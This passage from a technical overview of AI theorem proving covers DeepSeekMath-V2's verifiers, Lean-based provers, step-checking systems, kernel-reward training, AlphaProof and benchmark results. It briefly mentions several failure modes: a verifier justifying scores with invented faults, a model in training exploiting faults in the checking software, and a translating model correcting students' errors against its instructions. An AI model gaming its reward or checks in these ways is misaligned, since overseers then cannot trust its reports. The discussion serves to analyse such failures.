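The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to lower e by training DeepSeekMath-V2, which it released in November 2025. It collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write solutions, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. DeepSeek then trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and predict the experts' score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts' score.

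A verifier could still give a flawed proof the correct score of 0 and justify it with invented faults. So the developers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward for an accurate score by the meta-verifier's rating, so the verifier could no longer earn full marks with invented faults. The average quality of its analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier made the explanations more faithful, which is useful to anyone who reads them, but there is no sign that it reduced the number of wrong proofs accepted.

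The model that writes the proofs must also assess them. Leaving aside a check on the format, its reward is

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

A model that writes a wrong proof and calls it perfect scores 0. If it writes the same proof but describes the faults accurately, it scores 0.24, and a complete proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. This rewards the model for admitting errors, and rewards it more for fixing them. But the scores come from the verifier, so if the verifier and the meta-verifier both miss an error, a wrong proof that the model calls perfect also scores 1.

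As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the developers needed new labelled examples. In the last two rounds of training, they replaced the experts with an automatic procedure. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every fault it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed no faults, the procedure labelled the proof correct. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with expert judgement. However, if a proof's only error is one that the verifier always misses, the proof goes into the next round of training labelled as correct, so the procedure can't remove that blind spot and may reinforce it.

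On contest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times and used the criticisms to write better ones. It stopped after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Experts then graded the best proof for each problem. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90. Its proofs passed all 64 analyses on the problems it solved completely, and on the others it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

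These results show that a trained judge can guide a model to correct proofs of difficult problems, but they are weaker evidence about how often the judge accepts wrong proofs. The experts graded proofs for 24 problems from three contests, and only four of those problems ended without a complete solution, so there were few wrong final proofs for the judge to accept. In a separate comparison on 91 problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the grader was DeepSeek's own verifier. This favours a model trained to satisfy that verifier.

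### What a lower false acceptance rate does not give

Sixty-four analyses by the same model are not independent, so they give less protection than 64 independent ones would. If each analysis independently missed a certain error 80 per cent of the time, the chance that all 64 missed it would be less than one in a million. But if one wrong proof in a hundred contains an error that the model never notices, the model will accept at least 1 per cent of wrong proofs, however many times it reads them. Judges from different developers might share fewer blind spots, though they learn from much the same mathematical literature.

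A judge that does well on contest problems may also be much less useful on open ones. A very good judge might have s = 0.9 and e = 0.001. If half of all attempts are right, 99.9 per cent of the proofs it accepts are right. That share falls to 90 per cent if one attempt in a hundred is right, and to 47 per cent if one in a thousand is. People most need the judge's help on problems where p is small.

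Showing that e is as low as 0.001 would also take a lot of work. To be 95 per cent confident of it, researchers would need about 3,000 proofs that experts know to be wrong, and the judge would have to reject every one. The result would apply only to wrong proofs of the same kind, so someone would have to repeat the test after the next round of training, or for a new model with a more persuasive style. Kernels can have bugs, so the kernel's e is not exactly zero either, but it does not rise just because a proof is well written.

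A second model is still useful because it can find errors with little effort, and when it rejects a proof for a good reason, it saves an expert's time. In Le Duc and Liberti's protocol, criticism by a second copy of GPT-5 is only the first stage. Once that copy accepts the proof, the copy that wrote it translates it into Lean, a person checks that the formal assumptions and conclusion match the original ones, and Lean checks the proof. Le Duc and Liberti note that this establishes only the formal proof. The informal version could still contain an error, but the theorem no longer depends on it.

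Georgiev and colleagues arranged their checks in a similar order for Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. They worked in finite number systems, where the points can be counted. AlphaEvolve found promising sets in three dimensions, and Deep Think wrote proofs of formulas for their sizes. The team compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes, which gave them some confidence. For certainty, they had another system, AlphaProof, write a proof in Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians had to check the proof by hand.

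## How is a language model connected to a proof kernel?

A language model produces text and a kernel checks proof objects, so a third program has to connect them. It runs the model's text in the proof assistant and adds the result to the model's next prompt. The result may be an acceptance, an error message or a list of goals (statements that still need a proof). Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), in *Thinking Machines*, describe the same exchange with a person in place of the model. The person enters a tactic, and the proof assistant checks that it applies to the current goals and returns the new ones.

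Systems differ mainly in how much the model writes between checks. The model may write a single tactic, a whole proof, an outline with gaps, or ordinary prose from which individual steps are sent to the proof assistant.

### One tactic at a time

Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, trained an OpenAI model called GPT-f to write single proof steps for Metamath, a proof assistant with very simple rules. Their example is the goal 3 + 2 = 5. Metamath's library defines 5 as 4 + 1 and contains the theorem that A = B and B = C together imply A = C. To use this theorem, GPT-f has to choose B, and no mechanical rule is likely to find it. If the model writes 4 + 1, the goals 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5 replace the original one. The definition of 5 proves the second goal, and the model continues with 3 + 2 = 4 + 1.

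Many of the model's suggested steps do not lead to a proof, so GPT-f keeps a tree of everything it has tried. For each goal, it samples 32 steps, discards those that Metamath's rules do not allow, and adds the goals that the others produce. It then picks the goal with the highest score, which is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the steps leading there. A goal reached by steps of probability 0.5 and 0.2 scores 0.1, so GPT-f would first try a goal reached by one step of probability 0.3. The search ends when some branch has no goals left or the budget runs out. GPT-f proved 56.22 per cent of about 1,000 theorems that were not in its training data, while the best earlier system had proved 21.16 per cent. The Metamath community added some of its shorter proofs to the main library.

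Later systems kept this loop and moved it to other proof assistants. *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) describes a version in which Isabelle processes each step and returns either a new proof state or an error message. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes a much larger version in Lean, built by the company Harmonic. It reports using a model with more than 200 billion parameters to suggest tactics and estimate how promising each proof state is. One working tactic is enough to prove a goal, but if that tactic splits the goal into parts, every part must be proved. Aristotle therefore picks the most promising tactic and then works on the hardest resulting part first, since a failure there would waste any effort spent on the others. It also merges branches that reach the same goal.

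### A whole proof at once

A model can also write the complete proof, run it through Lean, and use the error messages to revise it until Lean accepts it. ByteDance's Seed-Prover works this way, which the Harmonic Team call its most fundamental difference from Aristotle. Both systems solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. In the two years before that, the two methods had alternated in the lead on other benchmarks. Some systems use both methods, including DeepSeek-Prover, according to *CombiBench* (2025).

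In a tactic-by-tactic search, the model receives the exact goals from Lean after each tactic. A model that writes the whole proof at once has to predict how Lean will transform each goal, and one wrong prediction early on can invalidate every later step. But it can plan the argument as a whole and needs far fewer exchanges with Lean.

### A false lemma and its repair

Suppose a model is in the middle of a longer proof. It knows that b is even and that a + b is even, and it needs a to be even. It states a lemma for this but forgets the assumption about b:

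```
theorem even_left (a b : Nat) (h : IsEven (a + b)) : IsEven a := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h
```

Lean accepts the tactic but reports an unsolved goal. The main part of the message is:

```
a b m : Nat
hm : a + b = 2 * m
⊢ IsEven a
```

The lines above the symbol `⊢` list what the proof can use, and the line after it gives what still needs a proof. Lean would print the same goal for a true lemma whose proof stopped too early, so the message does not show that the lemma is false. A model that treated the lemma as true could keep trying new witnesses indefinitely.

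Suppose the model tries small numbers instead. With a = b = 1, the sum is 2, which is even, but a is odd. The model can have Lean confirm this by proving the negation of the lemma:

```
theorem not_even_left : ¬ ∀ a b : Nat, IsEven (a + b) → IsEven a := by
  intro h
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h 1 1 ⟨1, rfl⟩
  omega
```

The proof assumes the lemma and applies it to 1 and 1. That yields a k with 1 = 2k, which `omega` shows to be impossible. The model now knows that it has to change the statement, and the counterexample suggests how, because b was odd in it. It adds the missing assumption:

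```
theorem even_left (a b : Nat) (h : IsEven (a + b)) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven a := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m - n, by omega⟩
```

Lean accepts this version, and the longer proof can use it because b is known to be even there.

### What each reply warrants

Only an acceptance by the kernel is a guarantee, however the model found the proof.

An error message is a hint. It reliably shows that this text fails at this point, but the cause may be a misspelled name, an unsuitable tactic or a false claim, and the place where Lean stops may be far from the real mistake. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, measured how informative such messages are. LeanSide is a teaching tool that translates students' written proofs into Lean and Lean's messages back into English. In sessions with students from a university linear algebra course, 61 of 97 messages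 about single steps described the actual mistake as a human collaborator would. Of the messages about why a whole proof was unfinished, only 3 of 13 did. The usual trouble was that Lean complained about some detail far below the level at which the student was thinking. (A language model had rephrased the messages, so some of the loss may have come from that.)

Failing to find a proof is almost no evidence that a statement is false. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) ran the same prover on 30,809 short formal statements with different limits on the number of attempts. The prover succeeded on 19,361 statements with one attempt each and on 25,417 with up to 32. So about 6,000 of the statements it failed to prove in one attempt were provable, and nobody knows how many of the remaining 5,392 are. LeanSide, which uses fast models so that students don't have to wait, marked 11 of 56 fully correct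 proofs as containing an error.

A proof of a statement's negation shows that the statement is false, and the kernel checks it like any other proof. Aristotle's search can switch from any goal to its negation, and it abandons any goal it refutes. This ability also helped find false exercises in Tao's Lean-based analysis textbook. When Harmonic ran Aristotle on several chapters, Aristotle found explicit counterexamples to four exercises and proved all the others it was given.

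A refutation applies only to the exact formal statement. In the loop above, the false lemma did not make the longer theorem false. If the model had mistranslated a true claim, Lean might have refuted the mistranslation even though the original claim was true.

### An outline with gaps

Far more proofs are written in ordinary mathematical language than in formal languages, and models trained on these informal proofs are good at sketching an argument. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses informal proofs to guide an automated prover in Isabelle. A person or a model first drafts an informal proof. Another model turns the draft into a formal outline, which states the intermediate claims but leaves their proofs blank. The prover then tries to fill in each blank.

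One of the paper's examples is the claim that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The draft starts from the inequality (a − 5/28)² ≥ 0. Expanding the square and multiplying by 28 gives 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 25/28. The claim follows because 25/28 is less than 1. The outline states each of these inequalities as a separate claim. Isabelle's own tools can prove such claims one at a time, though they might not find the step of completing the square.

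The automated prover alone solved 20.9 per cent of 244 contest problems from the miniF2F collection. It solved 39.3 per cent with outlines based on human drafts, and 38.9 per cent with outlines based on drafts from the largest model tested. The small difference suggests that a draft need not be as reliable as a human proof to be useful. Jiang and colleagues could not check the model's drafts automatically, but they did not need to, because Isabelle checked the final proofs.

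Aristotle applies the same idea repeatedly and on a larger scale. A model writes an informal proof, restructures it as a series of lemmas with very short proofs, and translates the lemma statements into Lean. If Lean rejects a statement as malformed, the model receives the error message and corrects the statement. The tactic search then attempts the lemmas and the main theorem. If the theorem remains unproved, the model receives a list of the lemmas, each marked as proved or unproved. It keeps the proved lemmas and writes new ones, either because the plan was wrong or because the steps were too large for the search. During a long run, Harmonic also retrains the model on its own attempts at the problem.

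For the 2025 Olympiad, people translated the problems into formal statements by hand, but models translated all the lemmas. For geometry, Aristotle used a separate solver outside Lean, whose solutions were also machine-verified. On problem 4, one of its informal drafts used "decreasing" to describe three kinds of sequence: those that fall at every step, those that never rise, and those that fall at some point. The argument was wrong as written, but Aristotle repaired it while writing the Lean proof and kept its main idea. Outside users can also access Aristotle through an online interface. *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, a 2026 case study, applied it to the Grasshopper Problem from the 2009 Olympiad.

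In this arrangement, only the main statement has to match what people meant, and a badly translated lemma does little harm. Suppose a lemma's hypothesis is n ≥ 1 in the draft but n > 1 in the translation. If the weaker lemma is true and still suffices for the theorem, the final proof is correct. If it doesn't suffice, Lean reports a gap where the proof uses it. The mistake may waste computing time, but it cannot make the theorem wrong, because the kernel checks how all the parts fit together.

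### Checking single steps of ordinary reasoning

Sometimes a solution written in ordinary language needs checking but doesn't need a complete formal proof. Safe and Hermes, two systems developed with Huawei researchers, translate individual steps into Lean and leave the rest as prose.

Safe checks solutions after a model has written them. It takes five solutions to the same problem and splits each into steps. For each step, GPT-4o writes a formal statement with the earlier results as assumptions and the new result as the conclusion. For example, one step replaces (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) with 4·6·1, given that n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7. The formal statement is that, under this assumption, the two products leave the same remainder when divided by 7. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 then makes up to 16 attempts to prove each statement.

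Safe labels each step "proved", "not proved", "not translated", or "no check needed". A very small neural network takes only the sequence of labels as input and estimates whether the solution is right. Safe combines this estimate with the score of a model judge that reads the steps, and selects the solution with the best combined score.

Liu and colleagues tested Safe on school problems (GSM8K), harder contest problems (MATH-500) and university problems (CollegeMath). On MATH-500, a single solution by Llama 3.1 8B was right 49.1 per cent of the time. Using the best of four model judges to choose among five solutions raised this to 58.1 per cent, and Safe reached 60.0 per cent. No method of choosing could exceed 70.8 per cent, the share of problems for which at least one of the five solutions was right. Choosing by the labels alone gave 55.1 per cent, so the labels are informative, but they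 added only about two points to the best judge's result.

Hermes checks steps while the model is still reasoning. The model pauses, sends one step in English to the checker, and continues once it has the result. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *HERMES*, describe four parts:

- The reasoning model decides which steps to send.
- A translator writes the step as a Lean statement, which another model translates back into English and compares with the original.
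- A prover attempts the statement and its negation in parallel.
- A memory stores the confirmed steps and supplies the three most relevant ones as assumptions for later checks.

In Hermes, the reply to the model labels the step correct or incorrect, or reports that the check failed. A fourth label covers text with nothing to check. Hermes labels a step incorrect only if its prover has proved the negation, so it distinguishes refuted steps from those the prover could not settle. Safe does not make this distinction, because its prover never tries to prove the negation.

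The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with Hermes, from one attempt at each problem. AIME 2025 is an American school competition, and HARDMath2 contains graduate-level applied mathematics.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | CollegeMath | HARDMath2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8 → 91.2 | 20.0 → 30.0 | 69.1 → 73.0 | 4.3 → 6.6 |
| o3-mini | 95.8 → 97.2 | 63.3 → 86.7 | 75.2 → 78.9 | 23.2 → 31.3 |
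| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.8 → 97.4 | 46.7 → 66.7 | 78.0 → 83.3 | 22.7 → 30.3 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so DeepSeek's gain of 20 percentage points means six more correct answers. The abstract's "up to a 67% accuracy improvement" seems to be a relative gain over a weaker baseline, which took the most common of five answers and scored 40.0 per cent. Hermes used about as much text as the model alone, and at most a quarter as much as writing five solutions and choosing among them.

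Translation quality mattered a great deal. When Ospanov and colleagues allowed only one attempt at translating each step, DeepSeek-V3.1 with Hermes scored between 15 and 17 per cent on HARDMath2, below the 22.7 per cent it scored with no checker. With four attempts at both translation and proof, it scored 30.3 per cent.

### Unchecked steps and altered translations

All these percentages measure only how often the final answer was correct. Neither system can guarantee that the reasoning is correct, because many steps never reach the kernel in a form it can accept. Of the 43,652 steps that Liu and colleagues analysed, the prover proved 25,017, or 57 per cent. Some of the others needed no check, and the rest had either no usable translation or no proof.

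Whether a step can be proved is a weak guide to whether the solution's final answer is right. Of the proved steps, 43 per cent came from solutions with a wrong final answer, while 40 per cent of the steps that the prover could not prove came from solutions with a right one. The proved steps in wrong solutions may still be correct, since one bad step elsewhere is enough to make the answer wrong.

Suppose Lean confirms 16 of a solution's 20 steps, and each of the other four has a 95 per cent chance of being right. Suppose also that each confirmed step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong because the translation changed its meaning. If these chances are independent, the whole solution is right with probability 0.95⁴ × 0.99¹⁶, or about 69 per cent. Better proof search can raise this figure only by reducing the number of unchecked steps.

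A translation can turn a correct step into a false statement or into one that is weaker than the original. Safe's instructions to GPT-4o include a sample step that correctly finds a = −3 by setting x = 2 in an equation. The Lean version, as printed, sets x = 3, so it is false and no prover could confirm it. Another example translates the general rule that a number is divisible by 3 if the sum of its digits is. The theorem that Lean proved covers only numbers of the form 21420 + N, which is enough for the problem but much narrower than the rule.

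A model that revises a translation until Lean accepts it may also correct errors that the translation should preserve. LeanSide has to check what the student wrote, mistakes included. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip that left the claim impossible to express in Lean, such as omitting a transpose so that two matrices no longer had matching dimensions. The translating model revised the claim until Lean could express it, and corrected the slip despite instructions to preserve errors. Lean then checked a step that the student had not written. This kind of revision helped Aristotle when it repaired its own draft, because nobody needed the draft to be right. Guo and colleagues also found one wrong step that passed unchecked because LeanSide had mistaken it for a repetition of a known fact.

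Ospanov and colleagues illustrate the benefit of Hermes with an example that contains a gap of this kind. The model has to solve sin(arctan x + arccot(1/x)) = 1/3. Hermes confirms that arctan x = arccot(1/x) for x > 0. The model then writes that the check established this for every x except 0, and uses the broader claim to reach 3 ± 2√2, which the paper presents as correct. Mathematicians define arccot of a negative number in two ways. The broader claim is true if arccot takes values between −π/2 and π/2, but false if it takes values between 0 and π, in which case −3 ± 2√2 are also solutions. Under either definition, Hermes had confirmed the step only for positive x.

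## What does training against a proof kernel change in a model?

Putting Lean's feedback in a model's prompt helps with the current proof but doesn't change the model. Developers can also use the kernel's results to train the model, so that it more often writes proofs the kernel accepts. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's output and adjusts the model to make high-scoring output more likely.

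### The training loop

The loop needs a large collection of formal statements but no proofs of them. One round goes like this:

1. Draw a formal statement from the collection.
2. Have the model write several attempts at a proof, with or without a tree search.
3. Run each attempt in Lean. The reward is 1 if the kernel accepts a complete proof of exactly that statement, with no `sorry` and no new axioms. Otherwise it is 0.
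4. Adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to write the accepted proofs.
5. Go back to step 1 with the adjusted model.

In the simplest version of step 4, called expert iteration, developers collect the accepted proofs and train the model to imitate them. Other versions also train it on the rejected attempts. Suppose Lean accepts two of eight attempts, so the average reward is 0.25. Each accepted attempt scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each rejected one scores 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The update makes the accepted attempts more likely and the rejected ones less likely, in proportion to these scores.

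Nobody has to write or grade a proof, and a wrong proof earns nothing for reading well, as it might from a model judge. (A model in training may still learn to exploit faults in the checking software.)

### When every attempt fails

The kernel gives no partial credit, so a twenty-step proof with one wrong step scores the same as nonsense. If every attempt at a statement fails, expert iteration has no successful proofs to train on, and the comparison method provides no training signal because every attempt's score equals the average.

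If an untrained model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of proving a hard statement on each attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8 per cent. The model would therefore learn nothing from more than 99 in 100 such statements.

Sometimes the reward is zero for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) tested a prover called h1 on six formal versions of Erdős problems. Every attempt on one of them, Erdős 125, exceeded Lean's time limit. A training loop would have given all of these attempts a reward of zero, however good their ideas were.

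Programs that learn Go by playing against themselves avoid this problem, since the opponent is always as strong as the player. OpenAI points out that a theorem prover has no opponent. If a statement is too hard, there is no obvious way to turn it into easier ones to practise on. The prover also chooses from infinitely many moves, because a tactic can contain any expression, such as the witness m + n. A language model helps choose moves by suggesting such expressions, but the practice problems have to come from elsewhere.

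One source is a curriculum, a collection of statements ranging from easy to hard. The model proves a few easy ones, learns from those proofs, and can then prove slightly harder ones. Another source is variants of a single hard problem, some of which are probably easier than the original.

A third remedy deals with false statements. A model can never earn a reward for proving that a is even whenever a + b is even, because the claim is false, but it can prove the negation with a = b = 1. If the model may try to prove either a statement or its negation, one of the two has a proof, except for the rare statements that the axioms do not settle. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus works on files that it can edit only in marked places. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* explains that one of these places can hold the conjecture's truth value, so the system can choose whether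 to prove or refute it.

### OpenAI's statement curriculum

Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, showed that a curriculum could work without any proofs for the harder statements. They used a version of OpenAI's GPT-f that writes Lean instead of Metamath. It has 774 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its practice statements came from three places:

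- about 25,000 theorems from Mathlib
- 5,600 inequalities that a program generated by combining well-known ones, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality
- 327 problems, mostly from textbooks for school competitions, that people translated into Lean by hand.

In each round, the model searched for proofs, and the developers retrained it on all the proofs it had found so far and on human proofs from Mathlib. The model also learned to estimate how long a proof of a goal would be, so the search could try promising goals first. Goals that the search had visited but never proved served as negative examples.

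The generated inequalities had seven levels of difficulty, with 800 inequalities at the hardest level. After several rounds, the retrained model had proved six of those 800, although the developers had supplied no proofs at that level. A model that kept searching without retraining proved none. It made only one attempt at each statement per round, so a much longer search might have found some proofs. Still, the difference is good evidence that the retrained model had learned something from easier proofs that it could use on harder ones.

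The main test was miniF2F, the collection of contest problems that Draft, Sketch, and Prove also used. It has 244 validation problems and 244 test problems. The table gives the percentage solved by an earlier model, the new model at the start of the loop, and the new model after eight rounds on the full curriculum.

| Half and number of attempts | Earlier model | Start of loop | End of loop |
|---|---|---|---|
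| Validation, 8 attempts | 29.3 | 35.5 | 41.2 |
| Validation, 64 attempts | – | 41.2 | 47.3 |
| Test, 8 attempts | 29.2 | 31.1 | 34.5 |
| Test, 64 attempts | – | 33.6 | 36.6 |

OpenAI announced a rise from 29.3 to 41.2 per cent. About half of it came before the loop started, from better pretraining, more search per attempt and a first round of learning from proofs of Mathlib theorems. The gain on the test half was smaller, about five points. Tsoukalas (2024), who helped create a later benchmark, noted that many developers had used the validation half for purposes other than evaluation, which is another reason to prefer the test figures.

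The second row shows that the model needed 64 attempts per problem to solve 41.2 per cent of the validation half before the loop, and eight afterwards. On contest problems, then, most of the visible effect was that the model found proofs with less searching. The share of Mathlib theorems it proved among those it practised on also rose from 67.8 to 76.0 per cent, and the average length of these proofs fell from 4.8 tactics to 4.0.

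OpenAI's example of a learned skill is proving that ((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!)/n! is a perfect square. The model generated n + 1 as the number to square, and two tactics confirmed it. But Polu and colleagues found that the model could rarely chain more than two or three steps of this kind. The full run took the equivalent of about 2,000 days of computing on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, though in practice many chips share the work.

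### AlphaProof

OpenAI's team had to translate its 327 contest problems by hand, and the model solved only 100 of them. Polu and colleagues suggested that machine translation could supply far more statements. Google DeepMind used machine translation this way for AlphaProof, which it announced in July 2024. The team, led by Thomas Hubert, Rishi Mehta and Laurent Sartran, published the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

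Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the team trained a Gemini model to translate mathematical problems written in ordinary language into Lean, and applied it to about a million problems. According to Nature Asia (2025), this produced 80 million formal statements. That is roughly 80 per problem, so many must be different translations of the same problem.

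AlphaProof pairs a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm behind DeepMind's self-taught chess and Go programs. Like GPT-f and Aristotle, it builds a tree of proof states from tactics that its network suggests. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how the search returns more often to branches that look promising. After many visits, the number of times the search has tried each tactic is a better guide to the next move than the network's first suggestion.

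For weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof trained its network by proving or disproving millions of statements. Every proof that Lean verified went back into training, which improved the network's suggestions for the next search.

Weeks of general practice were not enough for the hardest contest problems, so AlphaProof ran the same loop during the contest on variants of the problem it was trying to solve. Rute (2024), relaying an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, says the system might first try a statement for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit. If the problem is about all real numbers, a proof for the rationals doesn't solve it, but it earns a reward that makes the tactics used there more likely in the next attempt at the full problem. The network ends up specially trained for one problem. This would be cheating in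 an exam for people, but it doesn't weaken the proof, which Lean checks like any other.

The results at the Olympiad were:

- AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. One of these was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved.
- A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem.
- Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

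The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42. That score was at the top of the silver-medal range, one point short of gold.

People translated all six problems into formal language by hand, so the interpretation of the contest problems did not depend on AlphaProof's own translator. Google DeepMind also credits nine Lean experts and a team that built informal systems for tasks such as working out the final answer. When a problem asked for an unknown value, AlphaProof generated candidate answers and tried to prove or disprove each. The systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

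### Why wrong translations are still useful

Nobody could check 80 million translations by hand, and many were probably wrong. Such errors matter much less for training than one might expect, because the reward depends only on whether the model proves the formal statement.

An exercise might ask for a proof that x² > x for every real number x greater than 1. If the translator dropped the condition, the statement would be false, and AlphaProof could disprove it with x = 1/2, since 1/4 is less than 1/2. That disproof would be correct and good practice for the model. If the translator wrote "greater than 2" instead, the statement would be true but weaker than intended, and its proof would also be sound. A poor translation can even help the model work up to the original problem if it happens to be easier.

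Neither result answers the exercise. The first would suggest that the exercise is false, and the second leaves out the numbers between 1 and 2. This is why AlphaProof could learn from machine translations but needed humans to translate the Olympiad problems.

Some mistranslations waste effort. If the translator writes both x > 1 and x < 0 as assumptions, they contradict each other and anything follows from them. The model then earns a reward for finding the contradiction, and too many such statements would teach it to look for contradictions instead of proofs.

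### The provers of 2025 and 2026

Later systems still rewarded proofs that the kernel accepted, but changed how the model produced them. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 works from outlines with gaps, as Draft, Sketch, and Prove did. According to lecture slides from a Harvard course, a large reasoning model writes the outline in Lean and a specialised prover with 7 billion parameters fills each gap. This makes rewards much more common. Suppose an outline has five gaps, and the prover fills each with probability 0.2. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds with probability 0.2⁵, about once in 3,000 attempts. If the prover works on each gap separately and keeps what it has proved, it needs about 25 attempts in all. One proof built this way, of a 1992 Olympiad problem, is about 280 lines long.

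Goedel-Prover-V2 generates practice problems of increasing difficulty and learns to correct its own proofs using Lean's error messages. ByteDance's Seed-Prover writes whole proofs and revises them. Its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, was also trained to call tools directly, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

These systems can be compared on PutnamBench, a set of Putnam competition problems that people translated into formal languages. Tsoukalas reported that when it launched in 2024, existing systems solved one of its 640 Lean problems. It now has 672. The 2025 figures below come from two lists of published results, Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025* and *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*. The last figure comes from the developer's own page, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026).

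| System | Date | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | September 2025 | 47 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | September 2025 | 86 |
| Seed-Prover | September 2025 | 331 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | 580 |
| Aleph | August 2026 | 672 |

The systems had very different budgets, so the table can't be used to rank their training methods. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 made up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Aleph called Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem, and 37,061 times for one. Its average cost per problem was $73.98 and the highest was $1,468.74, including failed attempts. Wizwand's December list shows AlphaProof at 56.1 per cent with a budget of 500 TPU-days, apparently for each problem (a TPU is Google's chip for neural networks).

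Aleph's perfect score on PutnamBench depended on Logical Intelligence correcting 28 statements that did not match the original problems. The PutnamBench team accepted the corrections. The problems also come from past competitions, so a model may have been trained on an informal solution and only had to translate it into Lean. Logical Intelligence built and fine-tuned Aleph to prove that software is correct, but has published almost nothing about how it did this.

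It has also become less clear that a good Lean prover needs special training. On the same list from September 2025, Hilbert, which combines a general language model with a specialised prover, solved 462 problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the general model and only 88 with the open model gpt-oss-120b, though the specialised prover may have differed too. Liu (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, announced a system built entirely on general models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2) that solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, one more than Seed-Prover 1.5. Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, also put an agent framework around general models that reason well in prose but struggle to write Lean.

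By the autumn of 2026, general models needed less help with formal proofs. ProofBench has 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level, with formal statements that experts have checked. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, a model can search Mathlib and run code for up to 40 turns per problem. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) lists four models with perfect scores on 29 October, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 56 cents per problem. These scores don't show that training on kernel verdicts is unnecessary, because the companies that train general models may use Lean rewards themselves, and they publish few details. Harder tests also exist, such as Lean's public leaderboard of formalisation problems, where Axiom Prover leads with 264 solved.

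Training a model on its own verified proofs does not always produce large gains. *Euclean* (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 attempt geometry problems in Lean, once or twice each, then trained it on the proofs that compiled. Its success rate rose only from 13.6 to 15.1 per cent. *Euclean* attributes the small gain to how little geometry existing collections of formal proofs contain.

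### Does the model's ordinary mathematics improve?

All the scores so far count proofs that Lean accepted. Training raises p, the chance that an attempt is right, but Lean rejects wrong attempts either way. If p rises from 1 to 20 per cent, the average number of attempts per accepted proof falls from 100 to 5, and an accepted proof is just as trustworthy as before. But four in five attempts would still be wrong, which matters to anyone who reads the model's proofs without a checker.

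Unchecked proofs are also usually in prose, and success in Lean may not carry over to prose at all. There is reason to expect some carryover, because the same network writes both and many provers plan in ordinary language before they write Lean code. If a plan relies on a false lemma, the formal proof will probably fail, so training should make such plans less common.

The reward applies to the whole attempt, including the plan, but Lean checks only the proof. Aristotle's plan for an Olympiad problem used "decreasing" in three senses and was wrong as written, yet the Lean proof that followed was correct. Rewarding this attempt in training would have reinforced the faulty plan along with the correct proof.

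Tactics also carry out steps that a prose proof has to show. OpenAI's model proved an inequality about the sides of a triangle with one call to `nlinarith`, a tactic for inequalities, and three hints stating that (b − a)², (c − b)² and (c − a)² are never negative. The model had learned which facts to supply, but the tactic did the algebra, so the reward gave the model no practice in writing out the algebra correctly.

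Few experiments test this question directly. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) comes closest, though it concerns logic puzzles in English rather than mathematics. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one collection of puzzles, using formal verification as the reward, and tested it on two others. Average accuracy rose from 49.67 to 62.75 per cent on FOLIO and from 48.67 to 67.33 per cent on ProofWriter. Training by imitation instead gave 58.17 per cent on FOLIO and 50.22 per cent on ProofWriter, so nearly all of the gain on ProofWriter came from the reward.

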